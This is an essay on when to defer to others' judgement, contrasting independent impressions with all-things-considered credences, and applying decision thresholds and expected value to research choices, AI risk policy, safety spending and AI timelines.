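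In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, either because there were few scientists, because each collected little data, or because the two treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as reliable as groups with fewer connections and reached agreement sooner. Likewise, if each clinic had a hundred patients, the chance that they would all give up would be below 0.1% whether or not they pooled their results.

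When a problem is hard, the two models support different strategies. A small field should concentrate on its best idea if the probabilities are about right, but somebody should keep testing the alternative if they rest on a few weak studies, as in Palmer's day. Hiding results is a crude way to keep a field diverse, because researchers who endorse a minority theory can read everyone else's work, lower their credence in it accordingly, and go on testing it.

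### Choosing what to work on in AI safety

AI safety researchers face this choice when they pick a research agenda. Suppose Mei, a mathematician, is deciding between interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. After reading the arguments for agent foundations, she thinks it has a 20% chance of producing something that makes AI safer. Most people she respects are more sceptical, and after taking their views into account she puts it at 5%. She gives interpretability a 30% chance. Say 500 people work on interpretability and 20 on agent foundations.

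If each doubling of a field's size produces about the same amount of progress, the value of one more person is roughly proportional to the field's chance of success divided by its size. This ratio is 0.3/500 = 0.0006 for interpretability and 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for agent foundations. Mei would therefore do about four times as much good in agent foundations, even though she thinks it will probably fail.

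Mei also has to consider personal fit, meaning how well her talents and circumstances suit the work. Fleisher counts a researcher's skills, equipment and contacts among the reasons for endorsing a theory, because they affect how much the researcher can contribute. If Mei has a good mentor in interpretability and would get five times as much done there, interpretability becomes the better choice, at 0.003 compared with 0.0025.

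The choice depends on which of her two estimates she uses. At her independent impression of 20%, agent foundations would score 0.01 and still come out well ahead. The commenter who told Aird that people should choose their research by their impressions would presumably have her choose it. Aird's rule of deciding by all-things-considered beliefs would not, and it gives the better answer because the sceptics' opinions are evidence about whether the work will succeed. Her impression still counts towards her fit, since she will probably do better work on arguments she finds convincing. But if she uses it to raise her estimates of both her productivity and the agenda's chance of success, she counts it twice.

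She should also be careful with the number 20. A field may be small because nobody has noticed it, or because many capable people tried it and left. In the second case, her 5% should already reflect their departure. If it doesn't, the field will look more promising to her because they left, when their leaving is evidence against it.

### Research and policy

The economist Scott Sumner has long argued that central banks should aim for steady growth in total spending, but he would carry out the consensus policy instead if he became dictator. In *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets*, Sumner (2016) compares himself to a "worker ant" who does his part by reaching his own conclusions and nudging the profession towards the truth. But when he looks from "20,000 miles out in space", he finds no objective reason to prefer his view to Paul Krugman's.

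It makes sense for him to give up his own policy just when he had the power to carry it out, though it may look like a failure of nerve. A country has only one central bank, so it can't follow two policies at once the way the ten entomologists can work on two theories. Because they can divide the work, it is useful for some of them to choose the less likely theory. If they had to stake everything on one theory, they should all choose the warning theory, including the four who have spent years defending the other.

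A false theory also harms different people depending on whether it guides research or policy. If the bacterial theory of ulcers had been false, Marshall and Warren would have lost some years of work and perhaps their reputations. But if a health minister had relied on it in 1982 and ordered antibiotics for every ulcer patient, millions of people would have taken useless drugs. The fact that hardly anyone was studying bacteria in the stomach was a good reason for Marshall to study them, but no reason to prescribe antibiotics. Fleisher accepts that endorsement applies only within a field of research, and that people who are betting, building things or advising governments should go by their beliefs and credences.

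The boundary between research and policy is not always sharp. A government can try an unpopular policy in one town, which is closer to an experiment than to a national decision. Some research is also dangerous in itself. If Mei's work might help companies build more powerful AI before anyone can control it, its failure could seriously harm other people as well as waste her time, so the argument for letting researchers follow unlikely ideas doesn't apply.

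It can be hard to keep the two roles apart for years. Soter suggests that people accept a claim they don't believe in much the same way that they control an emotion. The contrary belief is still there, but they stop it from having its usual effects on how they reason and act. Lewis doubts that most people could spend their lives on a theory they expect to fail, and suspects that those who make great discoveries tend to be overconfident. He suggests that a community might leave exploration to overconfident people and rely on more cautious ones to evaluate what they find. If he is right, a government that wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is should be wary of asking only people who have spent ten years working on the assumption that one is coming.

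A government can still be right to act on a theory that is probably false. In 1982, a 20% chance that antibiotics would cure ulcers might have been enough to justify prescribing them, if the drugs were cheap and safe and the ulcers were severe. The justification would have come from that probability and what was at stake for the patients, not from Marshall's commitment to the theory.

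## Which probabilities belong in a decision

In 1982, a health minister considering antibiotics for ulcers would have needed to estimate how likely they were to work. The standard advice is to use your all-things-considered credence. This means giving your own opinion about an action's effects no more weight than the opinion of anyone else who is as likely to be right.

Suppose Ruth can buy her neighbour's house for $300,000, and it is worth $400,000 if the bridge stays open but $200,000 if it closes. The house's expected value (the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability) is above the price if the chance of closure is below 50%. Ruth's independent impression is 70%, but her all-things-considered credence is 25%, so she should buy the house. If she thinks 25% is the better estimate, it's hard to see why she should use 70% when her own money is at stake.

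Some people in the effective altruism movement think this advice would make everyone too conventional. One of them said that experienced people had advised against starting Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that both had become extremely valuable. FTX collapsed in 2022 and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud, but the argument doesn't depend on that example. Even if most unconventional projects fail, the few that succeed may do more good than all the conventional ones.

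### Ngo's example

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues against using all-things-considered credences at all. If you defy a consensus, you are more likely to be wrong, but you also create more value if you are right, because other people have not pursued the opportunity. Ngo thinks these two effects are often about the same size, and that people who act on deferential credences notice only the first.

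In his example, you have a new plan and give your own view and the experts' view equal weight.

| View | Chance that the plan works | Payoff if it works | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yours | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| The experts' | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Average | 50% | $550 | $455 |

If you average the chances and the payoffs separately and then multiply, you get 50% of $550, or $275. If you work out the expected value on each view and then average, you get $455. If the plan costs $300, you would drop it using the first method and go ahead using the second.

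Ngo is right that $455 is the better answer. The missing $180 is the covariance between the chance and the payoff, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

average of (chance × payoff) = average chance × average payoff + covariance

In your view, the chance is 0.4 above average and the payoff is $450 above average. In the experts' view, both are below average by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 0.4 × $450 = $180 in both cases, so the covariance is $180. It would be zero if the two views agreed about either the chance or the payoff.

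But the example doesn't show that all-things-considered credences are the wrong ones to use. Someone who has a credence of ½ in each whole view also gets $455. Their all-things-considered credence that the plan will work is 50%, exactly as in the bad calculation, and there is nothing wrong with that number. The mistake is to multiply it by $550. The plan pays only if it works, and if it works, your view was probably the correct one. The probability is 0.45/0.5, or 90%. The expected payoff, given that the plan works, is therefore

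0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

and half of $910 is $455.

The example also gives you no reason to trust yourself more. If you gave your own view a weight of only ¼, as Ruth did, the plan would be worth $232.50 by the same method, and dropping it would be the better choice. The payoff from success also doesn't always grow as more people disagree with you. One reader replied to Ngo that a pilot who tries a way of landing that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable may gain very little if it works and lose the plane if it doesn't. Success wouldn't be worth ten times as much if 99.9% of pilots were against it.

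Ngo mentions a third effect, which might be larger than the other two. People who back their own ideas try things, which teaches them skills and makes them more accurate later. This benefit counts toward the value of trying the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to work.

### The buried box

Ngo gave his example in a discussion with the economist Philip Trammell, who replied that the chance of success and the value of success are often correlated when nobody disagrees about anything. Suppose you see the corner of something sticking out of the ground. It could be a box of treasure or a huge boulder. You are more likely to be able to dig it up if it's a box, and only a box is worth digging up. The expected value of digging is

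P(treasure) × P(success | treasure) × value of the treasure

and all of these probabilities are all-things-considered ones.

Suppose the buried object is equally likely to be a box of treasure worth $1,000 or a worthless boulder, and that you would succeed in digging up the box 80% of the time and the boulder 20% of the time. Digging is then worth $400. If you multiplied your overall chance of success, 50%, by the object's average value, $500, you would get only $250. This mistake is not a reason to stop using probabilities when deciding whether to dig.

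Trammell also distinguished acting on an unlikely possibility from misjudging how likely it is. An opportunity that others have neglected can be worth taking at a 10% chance of success, so you don't need to believe that the chance is 90%. Start-up founders may benefit from overestimating their chances, but their estimates are still wrong.

Ngo didn't accept this. He thinks the right kind of probability depends on what you want to use it for, and denies that all-things-considered probabilities are right and a person's own are wrong. He now gives all-things-considered credences only with a warning that nobody should act on them. He compares them to a group's "all-people-considered" credences, which you might get by averaging every member's beliefs, and which wouldn't help the group much in deciding what to do. He also regards extreme deference as a kind of scepticism, and says its supporters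 have never given a principled rule for when to act on your own judgement against most of the other eight billion people on earth.

These arguments differ from the one about arithmetic, which Trammell had answered. The demand for a rule can be answered too. You should act against the majority when doing so has the higher expected value after you have counted the majority's opinion, as some of the ten entomologists should. But nobody has a reliable way to decide how much weight the majority deserves. The comparison with a group is more interesting, because members of a group often want different things, and averaging their beliefs can't settle those differences.

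### Combining plans instead of beliefs

Richard Ngo (2022) proposes in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* that people combine plans. He uses "worldview" to mean something like an ideology, a scientific paradigm, a moral theory or one person's whole outlook, as long as you can work out its implications without consulting any other worldview. He contrasts two procedures he calls the epistemic approach and the policy approach.

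| | Epistemic approach | Policy approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Use each worldview's track record to estimate how accurate its claims are | Use each worldview's track record to estimate how useful its advice is |
| 2 | Combine the worldviews' credences into an all-things-considered credence for each important claim | Find out which decisions matter most from the standpoint of each worldview |
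| 3 | Use those credences to make decisions | Combine the advice into one strategy, according to how useful each worldview is and how much each decision matters to someone who holds it |

Ngo lists five problems with the epistemic approach. One is the problem from the $455 example, which he illustrates with a university application. Suppose that on one worldview you would very probably get into MIT but regret going, while on another you have almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. If you average the probability of getting in and the value of going separately, you seem to have a fair chance of something fairly good, although neither worldview supports putting much effort into the application.

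Suppose your chances of getting in are 90% on the first worldview and 2% on the second, and that going would be worth −$20,000 to you on the first and $60,000 on the second. The separate averages are 46% and $20,000, which makes applying look worth $9,200. The average of the two expected values is −$8,400. The covariance is negative this time because you are likely to get in on the worldview where you shouldn't go. Again, you can get the right answer from all-things-considered credences by asking what you should expect MIT to be like if it accepts you.

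People with different worldviews may also disagree about what to measure, which is harder to fix. If one person thinks technical research is the best way to influence the future and another thinks cultural change is, they may have no common unit for comparing a research grant with a film. If they find one, a single worldview may dominate the decision. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomically large reward for your wallet. Even if the stranger has only a tiny chance of keeping the promise, a large enough reward gives the offer a higher expected value than anything else you could do with the money.

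When people have different values, even a common unit is arbitrary. You can multiply all of one person's utilities (numbers that represent how good each outcome is for them) by a thousand without changing any choice they would make alone. But if you then add them to someone else's, the option with the highest total will almost always be the one the first person prefers. One proposal is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same mean and variance across the available options. Ngo objects that the result then depends on how you list the options.

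For example, suppose you can go to Paris, go to Rome or stay at home. On one worldview all that matters is going to Paris, and on the other all that matters is going to Rome. After rescaling, Paris and Rome are tied. If you then split the Paris option into "Paris by train" and "Paris by plane", the worldview that favours Paris has two good options out of four, which raises the variance of its utilities. Rescaling therefore shrinks them more than the other worldview's, and Rome wins only because the Paris option was split.

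This difficulty can arise even when people think they are deferring only about facts. Someone who uses the charity evaluator GiveWell to compare malaria nets with cash payments relies on both its research into malaria and its judgement of how much income a year of health is worth. More research will help with the questions about malaria much more than with that judgement.

Two of the other problems concern the difference between good predictions and good advice. A set of principles may predict nothing in particular and still tend to work out well for people who follow it. Someone who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but may miss the one opportunity that mattered. Ngo is right that accuracy alone is a poor measure of advice. But a person with sensible all-things-considered credences needn't miss that opportunity. If one extreme claim in a hundred is true and leads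 to a million dollars, and each costs $1,000 to check, they should check them all, even though they expect each one to be false.

His last objection is that other people's opinions will far outweigh your own. Lewis accepts this, but Ngo thinks most people find it implausible. He argues that over the long run it is better to develop one worldview that you understand well than to follow other people's conflicting views, which you only half understand. He also hopes this would discourage people from deferring to each other in circles. His argument is a good reason to prefer a plan you understand, because you will probably carry it out better. But that advantage, like Mei's personal fit, can be included in an ordinary expected value calculation as a higher chance of success.

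### How the plans would be combined

The simplest way to combine plans is to divide a budget. If you are torn between two worldviews, you can give each a share of the money and spend it as someone who held that worldview would. Ngo notes that half the budget usually provides much more than half the value of the whole, because you buy the most important things first.

For other decisions, he suggests imagining a parliament. Each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to the weight you give that worldview. The delegates spread their votes over the possible policies, and a policy's chance of winning is its share of the votes. A delegate who cares a lot about one decision can trade influence over other decisions for more influence over that one.

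Ngo acknowledges that some plans can't be combined. If one delegate wants to go left, the other wants to go right, and both think it matters a great deal, one will be very unhappy. He thinks this is mostly a problem for artificial examples, because real choices nearly always include a compromise. But his own $455 example is one of the hard cases. If the plan costs $300 and you can only take it or leave it, your delegate votes for it, the experts' delegate votes against it, and a coin flip decides. Your expected profit is then $77.50, compared with $155 if you just go ahead. The delegates could do better by trading votes over several decisions, but you would have to know what else they were going to vote on.

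It's also much harder to check whether a worldview gives good advice than whether it makes true predictions. Someone may advise you about a dozen fields, but you will work in only one and never learn how the rest of the advice would have turned out, whereas you can check their predictions about all twelve. Ngo therefore expects that people will often have to judge advice by the predictions that go with it, and suggests giving more credit for being right about something surprising than for having exactly the right level of confidence. He argues that overconfidence often makes little difference to which option looks best. That is true, but overconfidence does affect how much to stake on an option. At even odds, a gambler should back the same horse whether its chance of winning is 60% or 90%, but one who mistakes 60% for 90% will bet far too much.

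A worldview may also deserve more influence over some people than others. If technical research is what matters, it is more important to tell a mathematician about it than a singer. Ngo imagines the delegates bargaining before they know which world they are in or whom they will advise. They would trade influence over people and worlds they considered unimportant for influence elsewhere. He says the details remain an open problem.

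Delegates can negotiate well only if they understand one another's worldviews, but the policy approach was meant for people who don't have time to reach that understanding. Delegates who did understand each other might also make threats, or misrepresent which decisions they cared about. Ngo replies that he is asking how to act when you can't merge two worldviews properly, and that people have good intuitions about fair compromise even when they can't calculate it. That seems reasonable for a few large decisions, such as how to divide a year's donations, but it gives much less guidance about what odds to accept on a bridge.

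### Looking inside a worldview

When Ngo posted his proposal on LessWrong, one reader liked the problem but called the policy approach "totally the wrong direction". The reader argued that averaging people's credences already treats each worldview as a black box, and that averaging their plans does so even more. The reader preferred to look at what each worldview says about particular questions. On this view, most worldviews support strong claims about only a few things, so on most questions at least one of any two has little to add, and you can use each where it is strong.

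Ngo answered that broad worldviews still clash. An environmentalist may know little economics and a free-marketeer may know little ecology, but each is confident that the details will support their view. He also mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often makes no strong prediction about any single part of the AI safety problem but is confident that no combination of the parts solves it. Paul Christiano thinks that some combination does, so you can't just add both claims to your own beliefs.

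For such cases, the reader advises treating each claim as a rule that has held up in many other situations. One of the rules must fail in this one, and the useful thing to do is find out which and why. Until you know, the accurate belief is that the claims contradict each other and that you don't know where the mistake is. After some discussion, the reader and Ngo found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Ngo said he had described the extreme case, in which you can hardly look inside the boxes, and that he too opposed forcing an answer by averaging credences.

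Ruth can use part of this. She learned more about the bridge from the specialist's phone call about the unrecorded repair than she could have from any formula for averaging. But if the seller of the house wants an answer by Friday, Ruth can't decide whether to buy just from knowing that somebody has made a mistake. She can hold a credence of 25% and still wonder who is right.

She can also calculate how much it would be worth to find out who is right. Suppose, as before, that she is 75% confident that the specialists are the better judges, and that the chance of closure is 10% if they are and 70% otherwise. If she buys the house now, she expects to gain $50,000. If she could find out first, she would buy only if the specialists were right, in which case she would expect to gain $80,000. Her overall expected gain would then be 0.75 × $80,000 = $60,000. This is $10,000 more than she expects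 from buying now, so she should be willing to pay up to that much to find out.

Ruth couldn't have calculated this from the 25% alone. If she and the specialists had all agreed on 25%, there would have been no disagreement to pay to resolve. So Ngo's complaint that people merge opinions too early is partly right. A single all-things-considered number is enough for one decision that depends only on whether the bridge closes. To decide whether to investigate first, Ruth needs to remember which views went into that number and how much she trusts each.

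### When the two methods agree

Dividing a budget between worldviews often gives the same result as maximising expected value. Suppose a donor has $100,000. She gives a credence of ¼ to the view that only technical research will do any good and ¾ to the view that only cultural change will. If each doubling of the money spent on a cause does an equal amount of good, and the two causes are equally important, she should choose the amount x for research that maximises

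¼ log(x) + ¾ log(100,000 − x)

The best choice is to give research $25,000, the same amount it would get if she divided the money in proportion to her credences. If the returns diminished more slowly, so that the good done grew with the square root of the money, research should get only $10,000. If returns didn't diminish at all, it should get nothing.

Open Philanthropy has defended spreading its grants across several worldviews partly on the grounds that doing so can maximise expected value. It argues that, under some basic assumptions, this can happen if several worldviews are highly plausible and putting all the money behind any one of them would bring strongly diminishing returns.

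The methods divide the money very differently when much more is at stake under one worldview than under the others. Suppose technical research, if it works at all, would do a thousand times as much good as cultural change. The same calculation then assigns it about $99,700 of the donor's money, while the policy approach still assigns it $25,000. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gives the real example of people who want to maximize total wellbeing and count everyone who could live in the distant future. They may conclude that work on global catastrophic risks has far higher expected value than any other cause.

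Open Philanthropy has another argument for diversifying, which applies when worldviews differ in their fundamental values. It thinks people with different values would probably choose some form of diversification if they tried to agree on common principles behind a veil of ignorance. Like Ngo's parliament, this argument makes most sense for people who would still want different things if they knew all the facts. Ruth and the specialists disagree only about whether a bridge will close. They will have nothing to bargain over once they know, so until then she should decide by her all-things-considered credence.

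## When the gap between the two numbers changes a decision about AI risk

Ruth's two estimates, 70% and 25%, led to opposite decisions about the house because the dividing line at $300,000 was a 50% chance of closure. If the seller had asked $240,000, the dividing line would have been 80%, so she would have bought the house on either estimate and would not have needed to decide how far to trust the specialists. Some decisions about AI also come out the same on either estimate, and you can find out which with a little algebra.

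### The threshold

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of L. The measure prevents an expected loss of r × p × L, so it is worth taking if

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The gap between someone's two estimates changes the decision only if the threshold lies between them.

If L is set to 100, costs are percentages of everything at stake. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk and costs 0.1 then has a threshold of 0.1 / (0.1 × 100), or 1%. If it costs 3 instead, the threshold is 30%. Making companies test their models for dangerous abilities might be an example of the cheaper measure, and a long halt to AI development might be an example of the more expensive one, though nobody has good figures for how much risk either would remove.

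Hinton and the essayist from the debate about AI doom each gave both an impression and an adjusted estimate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a wider disagreement. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Suppose these are independent impressions, and a typical member of each group then gives a weight of ¼ to the worried group's figure and ¾ to the sceptics'.

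| Person | Impression | After deferring | Tests (threshold 1%) | Halt (threshold 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | Above 50% | 10–20% | Yes on both | Only on the impression |
| The essayist | 42% | 17% | Yes on both | Only on the impression |
| Worried participant | 20% | 5% | Yes on both | No on both |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 5% | Only after deferring | No on both |

These four people disagree about both measures before deferring. After deferring, they all support the tests and oppose the halt, although their estimates still range from 5% to 20%. They would still disagree about a measure with a threshold of 10%, which the essayist would support and the last two would reject.

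The agreement about the tests depends on how people combine their estimates. If the sceptic averages probabilities, a weight of just over 4% on the worried group's figure is enough to pass the 1% threshold, but averaging the logarithms of the odds requires a weight of about 40%. With the weight of ¼ used in the table, averaging the logarithms gives 0.45%, so the sceptic would reject the tests.

One of the sceptics in the project thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance called for the same policy, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This is true of the tests and of anything with a lower threshold, but a measure with a threshold of 10% would be justified at 25% and not at 1%. Many of the most contested proposals about AI are expensive, which raises their thresholds.

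People who agree about the danger, p, may also disagree about r, the share of it that a remedy would remove. If the tests removed only 0.3% of the risk instead of 10%, the threshold for supporting them would rise from 1% to 33%, and Hinton would support the tests on his impression but not on his adjusted estimate. Someone who defers to experts about the danger should therefore also ask how much those experts think the remedy would reduce it.

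A fixed limit on risk doesn't account for the cost or effectiveness of measures to reduce it. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Both estimates are far below 10%, but the 1% estimate would justify a cheap measure that is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%.

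The largest decision is whether to build transformative AI at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should do so only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, even if AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. The sceptic's 0.12% is below this threshold, but a sceptic who averaged probabilities and gave the worried group a weight of even 1% would be above it. The threshold is disputable, since the economist Charles Jones found in earlier work that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

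### How much to spend

A government that has decided to reduce the risk must also decide how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates the best share of national income to spend on making it safer.

In the model, a typical person has an income of y and spends x on reducing the risk, which leaves c = y − x to live on. This goes on for a period of about ten years. Humanity then goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

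u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. They should keep spending until giving up another dollar of consumption would cost them as much as the extra safety is worth. The risk itself is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e⁻ᵃˣ

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and a measures how effective the spending is.

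Jones assumes a risk of 1%, half of which spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, about what US government agencies assume, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This amount is less enormous than it seems, because avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, and US GDP per person is about $85,000 a year. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

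| Risk with no spending | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Someone whose impression is 2% and whose all-things-considered credence is 0.5% should want to spend 8.3% of GDP, rather than the 23.2% that the impression alone would justify. Spending becomes worthwhile at an estimate of about 0.24%, and above that, every change in the estimate changes the best amount. But under either estimate, a government that now spends almost nothing should spend more. It can start before anyone has settled how far to defer, because the gap affects only how much it should eventually spend.

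Suppose a government thinks that the people who put the risk at 0.1% and the people who put it at 2% are equally likely to be right. It should base its spending on its own credence, 1.05%, rather than average the two groups' budgets. In Jones's model, the best spending at that risk is about 16% of GDP. The first group would spend nothing and the second 23.2%, so averaging their budgets gives 11.6%. That is too low because the first few percent of GDP do the most good, and the first group loses less from overspending than the second loses from underspending.

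The results are just as sensitive to how much the spending would reduce the risk. If it could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These ranges are guesses, since nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. Still, Growiec and Prettner, using a different model and a risk estimate from the bottom of the experts' range, also found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year.

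Counting future people raises the amounts further. Jones's 15.8% becomes 29.5% if we include one future generation as large as the present one. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to count future people, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also warn that the longtermist argument, which rests on the value of the far future, would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A large enough L makes the threshold, C / (rL), so small that almost any two estimates are above it, and the gap between them no longer changes the decision.

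### Planning for a range of dates

Deference can widen a timeline as well as move its midpoint, as it does for Greenblatt. Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must think their peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly.

Ord adds that even forecasters known for short timelines give a broad range of dates. In the forecast he used, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by US presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most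 likely would ignore the other 65% of the probability.

Ord wants governments to prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, but he also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

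Let q be the chance that AI arrives before a slow project produces its benefits. The slow project beats a quick one when it would be more than 1/(1 − q) times as valuable if AI didn't arrive first. That threshold is 1.25 at Ord's 20%, and 2.5 for someone with an independent impression of 60%. If that person's all-things-considered credence is 20%, which number they use changes the decision about a book that would do twice as much good as the quick alternative, but not about one that would do three times as much.

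Deferring to others can also raise your probability that transformative AI arrives early without moving the middle of your forecast. Suppose Nora is 90% confident that AI will transform the world between 2031 and 2035, and gives 5% each to earlier and later dates. She gives her own view a weight of ½ and the views of two other groups ¼ each.

| | Before 2031 | 2031–2035 | After 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
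| Nora's impression | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| First group | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Second group | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Nora after deferring | 16% | 60% | 24% |

Nora's median is still between 2031 and 2035, but the chance of an earlier arrival has tripled. If an emergency plan is worth making when that chance is above 10%, she should now make one.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements with one another each accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. A pooled forecast would therefore have roughly twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast, making it about 1.4 times as wide. This assumes that the experts mostly share the same evidence, since separate evidence could make the combined forecast narrower.

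### Where effort makes the most difference

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He thinks the same effort does more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem and the danger would be greater. He also thinks it is easier to plan for a world that still looks much like today's.

Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?* quantifies this argument. It estimates when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, then multiplies each period's share by the leverage of working on it.

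| When the decisions happen | Share of importance | Leverage | Share after adjusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The period with the smallest share of importance ends up with the largest share of the effort. For example, a student could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. In a simple version of the calculation, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 before the adjustment, while getting it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. After the adjustment, skipping the degree scores 87 and getting it scores 60.

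The leverage of 3 comes from roughly reusing answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and the essay's author admits that it may be totally wrong. But any leverage above 1.2 for the first period is enough to make the job the better choice, so a student who thinks the right figure is 1.5 would make the same choice as one who thinks it is 3. A reader should be more careful about counting the essay as a second opinion, because its author mostly defers to Greenblatt about timelines and also takes the shares of importance and the arguments about leverage from him.

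Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) objects that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. A few people may use AI to seize power if it arrives very soon, and authoritarian countries may have more control over it if it arrives very late. Its two authors each estimated the value of the future if companies automate AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and both rated 2035 highest.

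The two authors' estimates show how a large disagreement can have little effect on a choice. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one author rated the 2027 future at 0.21 and the other rated it at 0.044. But the choice between working on the 2027 case and the 2035 case depends on how the two futures compare, and the authors rated the 2035 future 1.29 and 1.54 times as good as the 2027 one. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much by working on the 2027 case should do so on either estimate. The disagreement changes the decision only for someone whose advantage in the 2027 case is between 1.29 and 1.54 times.

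Forethought tentatively advises people who can start useful research or policy work now to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well. It favours even later dates for people trying to improve the future in other ways. Forethought calls many of its numbers guesses and says it might have reached a different ranking on another day.

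### Paying to find out who is right

Because of the gap between her two numbers, it was worth up to $10,000 to Ruth to learn whether the specialists were right. The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a government thinks the worried group's estimate of 20% has a ¼ chance of being right and the sceptics' 0.12% has a ¾ chance. Its own credence is then about 5%, so it would reject a measure that costs 1 and is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10%. If it learned that the worried group was right, it would adopt the measure, for a net gain of 0.1 × 20% × 100 − 1 = 1. It has a ¼ chance of learning this, so the information is worth 0.25, a quarter of the measure's cost.

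For the tests, which cost 0.1, the information is worth only 0.07. The government would adopt them without it, so learning that the sceptics were right would only save some money. For the halt, which costs 3, the information is worth nothing, because neither estimate reaches 30%. Investigating a gap of any size is worth paying for only if the answer could change what someone does.

Nobody can look up which group is right, but some evidence will arrive before 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the most informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and used the interviews to write 75 questions about future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction from AI would change if it did or didn't happen.

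A question's value depends on both how much its answer could change a forecast and how likely that change is. A question about an event that would terrify everyone but almost certainly won't happen therefore has little value. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much a forecaster would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from an oracle who knew whether AI would cause extinction. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. Another, about whether AI systems would do things like freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting by 2030, scored 3.55%.

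The most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites did much worse, with the best scoring 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight forecasters, who had to judge very small probabilities quickly. But the contrast suggests that people who follow AI forecasts focus much of their attention on events that would hardly change their minds about extinction.

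Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't. A typical pair from opposite groups gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to reduce this gap to 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

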